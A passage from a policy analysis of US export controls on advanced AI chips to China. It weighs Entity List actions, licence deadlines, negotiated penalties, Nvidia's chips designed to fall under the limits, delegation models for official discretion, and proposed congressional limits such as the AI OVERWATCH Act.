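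The listing does not take back chips that Megaspeed already owns, though it may make spare parts harder to get. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether it would stop new sales of chips made abroad, because BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to cover such products. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS officials answered that existing rules already cover all advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster supports them, noting that the November rule kept the worldwide control on foreign-made advanced chips.

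About seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. Investigators may have waited to keep the company talking and avoid revealing evidence, and Nvidia's refusal to sell had already cut off the most direct source of supply. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department, saying other departments had pushed for a listing and "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as careful not to upset China, which suggests diplomacy affected the timing.

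The listing came after weeks of publicity and a week after a senator proposed a law to force a decision within 30 days. A smuggler who attracts less attention may therefore expect to wait longer than seventeen months to be listed. The listing also does not show that the freeze on Chinese companies has ended, because all seven companies are registered in Southeast Asia, although one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba.

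### The deadline of 17 February 2027

In its newest threat, the Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies will "face future export restrictions" unless they obtain a licence by 17 February. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres do not need a licence to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

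An operator has to obtain the licence by the deadline, and a pending application is not enough. Public comments close only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the rule. If BIS works slowly, many operators could miss the deadline through no fault of their own. Officials would then have to either cut off much of a regional industry at once or make exceptions. A general cut-off becomes less believable as more operators miss the deadline.

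The phrase "future export restrictions" does not specify the penalty, which could be a refused licence, an is-informed letter or a place on the Entity List. All of these affect later deliveries, but chips the operator already has keep working. The threat is therefore strongest against operators that plan to expand.

Suppose an operator earns 40 a year from Chinese tenants who have three years left on their contracts and whom it could not replace. At 8% interest, giving them up costs it about 103. If future American supply is worth 200 to the operator, it should comply when it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 52%. If it plans only a small expansion, worth 100, it would keep the tenants even if it were sure of being cut off.

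The assurance to those who comply is also weak. Under case-by-case review, BIS may still refuse an operator that applies, after the operator has told the government about its Chinese tenants. BIS already disputes the legality of some earlier arrangements of this kind, so operators might prefer not to apply. BIS could strengthen the threat by announcing that anyone who applies in time may continue until BIS decides, and that it will not use the application to penalise business it had previously treated as lawful.

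The rule's threat of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion gives their governments a reason to help detect it, but American importers would bear part of the cost.

### When a bargained penalty is worth more

Settling a case for a smaller penalty can deter violations better than threatening a harsh one, if officials are more likely to impose the smaller penalty. Suppose they would impose a penalty of 200 on only 40% of detected violators, because it would also hurt American suppliers. If half of violations are detected, the expected penalty is 40, which would not deter a smuggler who stands to gain 50. If they would instead impose a negotiated penalty of 120 on 90% of detected violators, the expected penalty is 54, which would.

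The ZTE settlement partly follows this logic. A permanent ban would probably have destroyed the company and ended its purchases from American suppliers, which ZTE said totaled more than $2 billion in 2017. The settlement brought in $1 billion and let officials observe the company's conduct, which a ban would not have done. The escrow made a further penalty easy to impose because ZTE had already handed over the money.

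The affiliates rule is harder to defend on these grounds because the companies it covered gave nothing in return. It was the Chinese government that gave the United States access to rare earths, which may well have been worth more than a year of wider restrictions. American carmakers and arms manufacturers needed those materials, and Chinese officials could have withheld them for as long as the rule was in force. The same can be true of the unpublished Entity List decisions, which give negotiators something to offer without a new public threat.

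But such a trade lowers the expected penalty for the companies concerned, however good the terms. It also shows Beijing that retaliation can win a suspension, which gives it a reason to prepare more retaliation and makes the next threat harder to carry out. An analyst assessing a dropped penalty should therefore ask whether the violator or its government gave something up in return. If the violator paid more than it had gained, as Applied Materials probably did, the next violator still has reason to fear a penalty. If its government made a concession on something else, the next violator will consider what its own government could offer.

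## Decide how much discretion to keep

Officials could settle with ZTE and make its case part of a trade negotiation because no rule had fixed the company's penalty in advance. Anyone who drafts an export commitment has to decide how much of that discretion officials need. Nvidia's response to fixed limits is the best argument for leaving them a lot of it.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia's A100 met both tests in the October 2022 rule (a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second). The company then made the A800 for China, with the same computing power but slower links, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

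| Chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | TPP per square millimetre | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

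Nvidia could sell the H800 freely, even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold, because its links were slow enough to pass the link test. When BIS dropped that test in 2023, Nvidia restored the fast links and cut computing power instead. The lighter controls in the 2023 rule cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell outside both groups, with a TPP just over 1% below 2,400.

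The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual H100's 80. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found from Tencent's documentation that the company had trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model at the time, on H20s. The paper attributes this to software that gets more from weaker chips. For example, storing some numbers less precisely can make training on an A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. A limit on TPP doesn't account for these gains, so it goes out of date even if nobody designs a chip to get around it.

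An official with discretion could have refused the A800 as soon as Nvidia offered it. Under the fixed limits, BIS took a year to close the gap.

### What officials know and cannot publish

Suppose an informant reports that a trading company is buying chips for a military laboratory. Under case-by-case review, officials can refuse the licence. If they had to write the reason into a rule, they might expose the informant, and the laboratory would find another trader.

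Publishing early can also defeat a control. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in October 2023 that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. It agreed that consulting companies first reduces unintended effects, but it chose to issue the controls first and correct them after receiving 43 sets of comments.

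Officials may also keep a threshold or a method deliberately vague so that violators cannot plan around it. If inspectors check only shipments of more than 1,000 chips, a smuggler will send many small shipments. But if they secretly pick a tenth of all shipments at random, a smuggler who splits a consignment into ten has a 65% chance that at least one will be inspected (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

That example supports secrecy about how officials look for violations, but not about what they forbid, because an honest buyer who cannot tell what is allowed cannot be sure of complying. Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that well-functioning institutions are partly transparent and partly secret, because different audiences watch different parts of their work. BIS could likewise disclose its conditions and deadlines to buyers, show the intelligence behind a refusal only to congressional committees,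 and keep its inspection plans secret.

### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) defines a rule as a command whose content officials settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content they settle afterwards. "Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence" is a rule. "Chips that would significantly help a foreign military need a licence" is a standard, because exporters learn what "significantly" means only when officials decide a case.

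A rule's level of detail is separate from how much discretion it leaves officials, as Kaplow (2012) stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A rule can be simple or very complicated. One company told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others would stop legitimate exports to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the text. Exporters can therefore face uncertainty even under a published rule, and giving officials less discretion would not remove that uncertainty.

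Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. In an invented example, a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per application to apply, while a standard costs $1 million and $50,000. The total costs are equal at 100 applications, about the number of extra applications BIS expected each year from its January 2026 policy on the H200. The rule would therefore be cheaper from the second year onward, but if BIS dropped it after 120 days, as it did with the Diffusion Rule, the agency would not recover the extra $4 million spent on writing it.

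Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. This helps a data-centre owner who has to build before applying for chips. It also helped Nvidia, whose engineers knew exactly which numerical limits to stay under.

### A ceiling for a biased official

Economists analyse this choice with a delegation model, in which a principal decides how much discretion to give an agent who knows more but has slightly different goals. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) traces the model to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s and 1980s on how far a company should trust a well-informed but biased manager.

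Suppose Congress is deciding how much freedom to give BIS over how many chips it licenses each year for one market. The right number varies with circumstances. Measured in tens of thousands of chips above or below its average, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6. Officials know the right number, but pressure from exporters makes them always want to license 4 (40,000 chips) more. The country's loss is the square of the gap between the number officials license and the right number, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

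The best fixed rule is to license the average amount every year. Its average loss is the variance of circumstances, which for an even spread is the width squared divided by 12, or 12²/12 = 12. Under full discretion, the amount licensed adjusts fully to circumstances but is always 4 too high, so the loss is 4² = 16 and the rule is better in this example.

Congress could also let officials choose any number up to a ceiling, c. Officials reach the ceiling whenever the right number is above c − 4. Raising the ceiling slightly helps in years when the right number is above it, and does harm when the right number is below it and officials would push up to it anyway. These effects cancel out when the ceiling equals the average right number over all the years in which it binds. In those years the right number runs from c − 4 to 6, so

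c = ((c − 4) + 6)/2, which gives c = 2.

The right number is below −2 a third of the time. Officials are then free to choose, and the loss is 16. The rest of the time they license 2, and the average squared gap is 16/3. The total is

(1/3 × 16) + (2/3 × 16/3) ≈ 8.9,

which is better than both the fixed rule and full discretion.

| Officials' bias | Loss under the fixed rule | Loss under full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss under the best ceiling |
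|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 25 | 1 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 36 | 0 | 12 |

The ceiling helps most at intermediate biases. When the bias is small, it barely improves on full discretion, and once the bias reaches 6, it is the same as the fixed rule. Discretion is worth having only if officials know more than the drafter. If they know nothing about circumstances and still have a bias of 4, full discretion loses 28, with 12 from their lack of knowledge and 16 from their bias.

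Washington is tempted to supply an ally too little, so the ally needs a floor. For a bias of −4, the best floor is −2. A drafter who cannot predict which way future officials will be biased can set both limits. Officials with a bias of 4 never want to go below −2, and officials with a bias of −4 never want to go above 2, so a band from −2 to 2 loses 8.9 in either case. In a supply agreement, the band would be a guaranteed minimum and a published maximum, with case-by-case decisions between them.

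### When a simple cap is enough

A central bank faces a similar problem. It knows things about the economy that the public does not, but it is tempted to claim repeatedly that conditions justify a stimulus. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a single cap on inflation, which leaves the bank free below it. A legislature does not need an elaborate contract that tracks the bank's claims and penalises it for making them too often. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be, and beyond a certain point it should leave no discretion. In their main example, that point comes when the temptation is as large as the most extreme downward shock, just as discretion disappears in the table at a bias of 6.

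The equivalent in licensing is a volume cap. In the model by Athey and colleagues, discretion is useful only because the bank has private information, and a cap can still vary with anything the public can observe. This weakens the case for discretion based on technical change, because anyone can look up a chip's TPP. BIS could, for example, set its threshold at a third of the TPP of the fastest chip on general sale in the United States. The threshold would have been about 5,300 when the fastest chip was the H100 and would be about 12,000 with the B200, without officials judging individual cases. Secret intelligence about a buyer is a much better reason for discretion, as are software gains that BIS cannot measure in advance.

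The result has exceptions. If the public later learns some of what officials knew, an arrangement that takes account of their past decisions can do better than a simple cap. Intelligence about a buyer often becomes less sensitive with time, so an inspector could review refusals and approvals after two years and tighten the next cap if officials' reasons were poor. The proof also assumes that circumstances in one period are independent of those in the last. Halac and Yared study governments whose circumstances persist. Export controls are closer to that case, since a country that diverts chips this year will probably still be a risk next year.

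Amador and colleagues start with a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Locking away all the money would leave nothing for real emergencies, so the person commits to a minimum level of savings and remains free to decide how much more to save. They apply the same reasoning to a government that tends to overspend, where the limit is a cap on spending.

The best arrangement always includes such a limit, because some requests are larger than any circumstances could justify. In the licensing example, the right number is never above 6, but officials want more than 6 whenever the right number is above 2. A ceiling of 6 would lose 12.4, still slightly more than the fixed rule loses, so the ceiling has to be below 6, which rules out some requests that could be justified.

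A simple limit is enough on its own only if cases do not become rare too abruptly as the quantity needed rises. Amador and colleagues show that when nearly all applicants need a small quantity and a few need a very large one, removing some of the middle options can work better. Most officials who would have picked a middle option then settle for the smaller amount still allowed, which is usually closer to the right one.

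A licensing policy can limit officials' discretion with a presumption and a list of exceptions. BIS could presume denial above a routine quantity, except for listed purposes such as an allied government's research centre, where it could approve much more. Without a list, officials can find a "special reason" whenever they want one, so the presumption barely restrains them.

It can even make sense to attach a burden that benefits no one to the larger choice. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) correct Amador and colleagues on this point in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best contract can include deliberate waste. A long mandatory wait for an exceptional licence may therefore be useful if only applicants and officials with a strong case would put up with it.

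### A price for breaking the limit

No drafter can list every emergency. If a war or a sudden shortage completely changes what a cap should be, one that suited ordinary years will do great harm. Lohmann proposes letting policymakers override a commitment, with a political penalty large enough to stop them from doing so routinely.

The licensing example shows how high the penalty for overriding the ceiling should be. If the ceiling is 2 and officials want to license 4 more than the right number, θ, obeying the ceiling gives them a loss of (θ + 2)². Overriding it would spare them a loss of 64 in the most extreme ordinary year, when θ is 6, and 484 in an emergency that raises θ to 20. Any penalty between 64 and 484 therefore makes them keep to the ceiling in ordinary years and break it in the emergency. The override also reduces the country's loss in the emergency from 324 to 16.

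If the penalty for overriding the ceiling is only 16, officials override it in a third of ordinary years. The country's loss in those years rises to 12.4, and it would have done better with the fixed rule. A low penalty can thus cancel the benefit of a well-chosen ceiling.

A career official who applies the cap may relax it before a minister has to override it. In Lohmann's account, a central banker gives way in extreme conditions just enough to avoid dismissal, so the government never has to dismiss the banker. A lack of formal overrides would therefore not prove that BIS had resisted political pressure.

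How much credibility a government loses by using its discretion depends on who is watching. Lohmann contrasts voters, who can remove a government but cannot follow technical excuses, with specialists, who can judge those excuses but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank often missed its money-supply targets, but it explained why to bankers, unions and economists, and its reputation did not suffer. Allied ministries, chip companies and congressional staff could serve as the specialist audience for export licences if officials had to tell them what they had overridden and why.

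Requiring officials to explain their decisions may not be enough. In *Rules, Discretion, and Accountability in Macroeconomic Policymaking*, Keech (1992) distinguishes having to justify a decision from facing a penalty for a bad one. In 1975 Congress told the Federal Reserve to announce its targets and publicly justify any departure from them. The economist Milton Friedman complained that the Fed took credit when things went well and blamed outside events when they did not.

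Friedman also wanted to judge officials by something they directly control. BIS controls how many chips it licenses and how long it takes to decide, but not how fast Chinese AI advances. An override clause could require the Commerce Secretary to name the listed emergency, publish the quantity, and subtract any excess from the next year's cap. Officials could then license fewer chips that year, even if everyone accepted their explanation for the override.

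Friedman compared judging each case on its merits to deciding free-speech cases one by one. He argued that a general rule improves expectations in a way that the same decisions made separately would not. The annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix therefore don't improve expectations as a general rule would, even if BIS renews every one.

### Do the H200's limits hold?

The January 2026 policy on sales to China looks like bounded discretion, with case-by-case review within limits on performance and volume. BIS says in the Federal Register that the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

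The volume cap is the firmest of these limits because it depends on past shipments to American customers, which officials cannot change. Exporters supply the figures, though BIS says it will routinely check them. The cap has probably not been tested yet, because few of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had been delivered by then. If all of those chips were the same model, exporters would have to ship about 1.76 million of that model to American customers before China could receive them all.

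The performance limits are weaker because officials can still approve a chip that exceeds them, though it goes back to a presumption of denial. If BIS's December 2025 approvals, given before the policy changed, included H200s, officials had already overridden such a presumption.

BIS can also rewrite any of the limits without notice, so the main deterrent to overriding them is the embarrassment of doing it in public. That may prevent small, frequent departures, but it is unlikely to stop a president who wants to include a better chip in a trade deal.

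The policy sets no minimum quantity and no deadline for decisions. It limits how generous officials can be to Chinese buyers but not how strict, which is reasonable for sales to a rival. If an agreement with an ally copied these terms, it would lack a limit on how strict officials can be, which is the term the ally needs most.

The terms for testing laboratories give BIS too much discretion, even for dealing with a rival, since it can disqualify a laboratory for any reason. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga suggests a tighter arrangement for less trusted countries. A company there could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips' security features. BIS would publish the security goals and judge whether each design met them, because it cannot specify technology that companies have yet to invent. One approval would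 cover all identical chips, and BIS could withdraw it only if the design no longer met the goals. Chip designers would then know which goals to meet and what could make them lose their certification.

### Signs of too much discretion and too little

If a company's licence terms change after its chief executive meets officials, while the published conditions stay the same, that is a sign that officials have too much discretion. Heavy lobbying over individual licences is a weaker sign, and the amount companies spend on lobbying proves little because they also lobby over the wording of rules.

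BIS also leaves differences between similar applicants unexplained. It approved twice as many chips for Tencent as for Alibaba, but this may only reflect what each company requested. An analyst would need to see the requests, the decisions and the reasons to find out. In 2022, one company asked BIS for statistics on pending applications, planned refusals, applications returned without a decision and licences with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that the law generally requires it to withhold licensing information unless release is in the national interest. BIS could still publish how many decisions it made for each type of reason, without naming anyone.

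A third sign is that investors wait for a licence before building, though weak demand could also be the reason. As with loan terms, comparing similar American-owned and local data centres without Chinese tenants helps show which explanation is right. If only the local projects are delayed, the licensing system is the likely cause.

When officials have too little discretion, chipmakers design products to fall just below the limits. Nvidia adapted its models for China to two successive rules, which is stronger evidence of this than one chip that misses a threshold by 1%. Fixed limits also become outdated. In 2022 the 4,800 TPP threshold was only 4% below the A100, then one of the best chips on the market. The B200 now has 7.5 times the threshold TPP, so exporters to many countries need licences for chips two generations old. Meanwhile, better software lets buyers do more with the chips that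 remain uncontrolled.

The control on the H20 suffered from both problems in turn. Nvidia designed the chip to fit a rigid limit, and officials, who had no published way to refuse it, sent a private letter. BIS could add a clause to its rules that lets it control any new chip designed to fall just under a limit, provided that it decides within, say, 60 days of the chip's announcement and publishes its reasons. Under such a clause, Nvidia would have known whether the H20 was controlled before it built up stock.

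## Bind the decision by domestic law

A clause requiring the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to answer Nvidia within 60 days would help only while BIS kept it, and BIS could delete it as quickly as it wrote it. A limit lasts longer if the officials it restrains cannot change it. Congress can write the limit into a statute, or give a court or another agency a say in the decision.

### Limits written by Congress

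On 18 December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to limit chip sales to China and five other countries. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have required BIS to send two congressional committees each licence application for advanced chips at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could have used that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the export.

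Mast's committee approved a stricter version in January by 42 votes to 2. This version sorts chips into two tiers (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). BIS would still have to notify Congress and wait before licensing chips such as the H200. It would have to refuse licenses for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells, and the president could not waive the ban. BIS would also have to refuse any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower tier's thresholds, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit between the tiers.

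In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which includes the 18-month ban on the strongest chips, into the Senate's defence bill. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved. Leaders of both chambers have since agreed to include three chip measures in the final bill, and Faisal gives their main terms.

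| Measure | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor inventories | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
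| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for partner countries to align their controls | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power to control remote access | Passed by the House in January; the defence package has its own language on remote access |

The ban would make American refusals harder to bargain away. Beijing won a suspension of the affiliates rule by restricting rare earths, but Commerce officials could not offer to suspend a statute. But if the president signs the bill in late December, the 18-month ban will end in June 2028, about seven months before the next inauguration, and the same administration could then approve the sales. The House committee's version froze the chip thresholds for at least 24 months after the government sent Congress an AI strategy, a freeze that would cover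 most or all of the president's remaining term.

The 30-day review is weaker than it looks because a president who wants an export to go ahead can veto a resolution blocking it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Khawam notes that Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale.

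Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually consults the committees confidentially, and a senior member can place an informal hold on a sale until officials answer questions. The executive can ignore a hold, as it did in February 2025 when it went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that this custom would develop for chips, because it depends on cooperation and the administration opposes the bill that would restrain it. In November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that tighter controls might win a veto-proof majority. But even if they did, that majority may not form again within 30 days for each new licence.

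A ban is also hard to lift when circumstances change. In 1998 Congress used a defence bill to move commercial satellites under the State Department's arms controls, amid concern that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers then advertised satellites with no American parts subject to those controls. Congress did not let the president reverse the move until January 2013. Khawam would prefer to extend notice and review to the strongest chips, arguing that the arms-sales law has lasted because it sets a procedure but not an outcome.

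Congress can also break export commitments. Both House versions would cancel every existing licence to export the chips they cover to China and the other listed countries. Chinese companies still waiting for licensed H200s would lose their licences, even if they had met every condition. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so those buyers need to check whether it keeps the clause.

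The House bills contain one promise about friendly countries. BIS could not require a licence under its two main chip rules when a "trusted United States person" ships chips there and retains ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and pass yearly audits. Commerce would have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allies, which commits it to very little. The exemption also would not affect other parts of the regulations, so an official could still send a letter stopping an exempt shipment under those rules, including the military-intelligence rule that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his June letter to Anthropic.

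The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen threats and weaken promises, because it gives BIS a new power without reducing its discretion. If it passes, the next developer to receive a letter like Anthropic's will no longer be able to argue that BIS has no power over remote access. Congress could limit the damage by requiring BIS to publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could already do this through its temporary category for items not yet on its main control list.

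### Protection for signed contracts

Congress has protected some foreign buyers directly. After the grain embargo, it passed a law that stops the president from blocking farm exports under contracts signed before a restriction is announced, if the contracts require delivery within 270 days. The law was signed in January 1983 and is still in force, but its protection lapses if Congress declares war or the president declares a national emergency.

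In July 1985, three years after the pipeline sanctions had interrupted existing contracts, Congress gave similar protection to other goods. A president who imposed export controls for foreign-policy reasons had to leave existing contracts and licences alone unless he certified three things to Congress: that a "breach of the peace" seriously and directly threatened American strategic interests, that stopping the exports would help address the threat, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

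Six months later President Reagan banned most trade with Libya under a different law, on economic emergencies, which had no such protection for contracts. The 1985 clause also never covered controls imposed for national security, the main ground for today's chip rules. The act containing the clause lapsed for the last time in 2001, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed it without replacing the clause. Non-agricultural buyers now have only the regulations under which officials must weigh contract sanctity along with other factors.

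A revived clause for chips would help an owner who had ordered servers before the interim rule of November 2026. It would protect the owner's deposit and next delivery, but not the investment in a building meant to take new chips for ten years. It would also weaken the threat of cutting off smugglers, who could keep receiving chips under old contracts, so it should exclude buyers against whom officials have good evidence.

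Buyers could also use contracts to stockpile. A company that normally takes 10,000 chips a quarter and expects a new control could sign for 100,000 and demand delivery within 270 days. A drafter could prevent this by protecting only as many chips as the buyer took in the previous three quarters, in this case 30,000. New buyers would need a separate allowance, which officials would have to set in advance.

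### Licences that officials cannot withdraw at will

Most BIS licences have a fixed term, usually four years, but this gives the holder little security because BIS can revoke them without notice. A licence meant to support a large investment should list the grounds for revocation, such as diversion by the holder or a defined emergency, and exclude unrelated foreign-policy disputes. This would make the holder more secure and also strengthen the threat of revocation, since owners would have more reason to guard their chips.

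Applicants also have some formal protection against delay and unexplained refusals. A 1995 executive order gives officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Before refusing an application, BIS must give the applicant its reasons, as far as national security allows, and 20 days to respond. But the 90 days exclude time officials spend waiting for more information or for assurances from a foreign government, and applicants get nothing if officials miss the deadline.

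A deadline is more useful if it has a default outcome. If an allied buyer meets published criteria and BIS has not answered within 90 days, the law could treat the licence as granted. For buyers in China, the law could treat silence as refusal. An understaffed office might let a dangerous export through or refuse applications just to meet the deadline. The law could let a senior official extend the deadline once, by 30 days, with a written reason.

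Compensation would make early withdrawal costly. In the supply game, officials with an effective discount factor of 0.665 would keep their promise if breaking it cost them about 10.3. If Washington paid that sum to the ally, a breach would cost the ally 19.7 instead of 30, and the ally would need only 33% confidence in the promise to build, rather than 43%.

American law has precedents for making the government pay when it changes policy. A 1981 farm act requires the government to compensate farmers for some embargoes that single out one country and one crop. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. A chip licence would need an equally clear promise. Officials generally cannot promise open-ended payments without authority from Congress, so the statute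 would have to authorize and cap the payments.

Compensation may protect investors better than it deters officials from revoking licences. A permanent Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the government, so the department that revoked the licence might lose nothing from its own budget. Congress could charge the payment to that department, though this might make officials reluctant to revoke a licence even when they should. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that people who expect full compensation for a change in the law invest too much in things the law may soon restrict. Paying only part of the loss would leave owners some reason to avoid risky tenants.

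### An independent licensing body

A different approach, drawn from central banking, is to give the decision to someone who is less tempted to break the commitment. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about output and jobs.

A small version of the model shows why the banker should care about both. Let output be y = π − πᵉ + u, where π and πᵉ are again actual and expected inflation and u is a random shock with a variance of 4. The public's loss is π² + (y − 1)², so it wants no inflation and output of 1. The banker minimises π² + w(y − 1)², where w is the weight on output, and chooses

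π = w − wu/(1 + w).

People therefore expect inflation of w, and the banker fails to raise average output. But the banker does reduce the swings in output that the shocks cause.

| Banker's weight on output (w) | Average inflation | Variance of output | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 4 | 5 |

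The banker with a weight of 0.5 does best. A banker who cares only about inflation ignores every shock, and so does worse than one who shares the public's preferences.

The equivalent for chips would be a licensing board that gives short-term gains less weight than politicians do. In a single round of the supply game, Washington breaks its promise because that earns 70 instead of 20. A board that counted the gain from breaking the promise at a fifth of its value would count 70 as 14 and keep the promise. It would still break the promise if doing so earned more than 100, as it might in a severe shortage at home. If the board also gave lost sales and retaliation a fifth of their usual weight, it would count the immediate loss from punishing a smuggler as 6 instead of 30. Independence could therefore make both promises and threats more credible.

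Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found much lower average inflation where central banks were more independent, without clearly lower growth or higher unemployment. But countries that dislike inflation may also choose independent banks. Posen argued in the 1990s that the financial industry's opposition to inflation could explain both low inflation and central bank independence. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, found that independence had little effect after allowing for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

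The wording of the law can also mislead. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the rate at which governments replaced the central bank's governor was a better predictor of inflation. An investor assessing a licensing board should likewise look at how long its members keep their jobs after they displease a president.

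Foreign policy is harder to delegate than monetary policy. A central bank has an inflation target that everyone can check each month, whereas a licensing board would have to weigh military risk, allied relations and exports, partly on secret evidence. The board might become too cautious to support a supply promise, because the harm from refusing too many licences would be hard to see, while one diverted shipment would bring public blame. The president also needs to combine chip exports with other matters in negotiations, and voters can hold a president responsible for the result more easily than they can a board.

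Congress could delegate part of the licensing decision to a board and let the president override it publicly. The US International Trade Commission, whose six members serve nine-year terms, works this way when it bans imports that infringe patents. The president has 60 days to disapprove a ban for policy reasons. In 2013 the Obama administration disapproved a ban on some older Apple products, the first such decision since 1987. A similar board could decide whether an allied data centre met published security conditions, and the president could reject its finding only by signing an order that gave reasons.

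Even a board of this kind would depend on its members being secure in office. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions whom Congress had protected from removal without cause, and the Supreme Court let dismissals take effect while lawsuits over them continued.

### More signatures and a judge for is-informed letters

Congress could leave licensing with BIS and restrain only the is-informed letter, its quickest instrument. For example, a letter could take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the State, Defense and Energy departments approved it, and after 60 days unless a judge confirmed it. Under that rule, the June 2026 letter would have needed the three departments' approval by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5.

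As in the supply game, requiring more signatures makes a promise safer but also weakens a threat. If each of the four departments independently favours punishing a violator with a probability of 0.8, all four agree only 41% of the time. The rule should therefore be stricter for cutting off an ally with a good record than for acting against a suspected smuggler. The departments all answer to the president, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes, and requiring their approval would stop a minister from acting alone but not a determined president.

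A judge is more independent but may lack the knowledge or the will to overrule officials on security. Cremean argues that courts will uphold export-related decisions, and the Export Control Reform Act already exempts most of those decisions from ordinary judicial review. Congress would have to remove that exemption for these letters and tell the court what to examine, such as whether the evidence supports the stated risk and whether a narrower order would have worked.

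The executive has two strong replies. The first is that Congress is slow. Mast's bill was still not law 352 days after he introduced it, and an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Officials who had to wait for a vote could not have stopped a dangerous model in June. The second is that officials sometimes rely on intelligence they cannot disclose, for instance because a foreign service supplied it on condition that nobody else saw it.

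Speed is a good reason to let officials act first, but not to excuse them from justifying the action afterwards. In foreign-intelligence cases, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance but must apply within seven days to a special court, which meets in secret. A judge could review the evidence behind a letter in the same way, and the recipient could see the unclassified part. The D.C. Circuit required such disclosure in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a navy site. But Ralls had already bought property in the United States, whereas a foreign customer waiting for chips would probably need Congress to give it a right to be heard.

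### Who could repeal the protection

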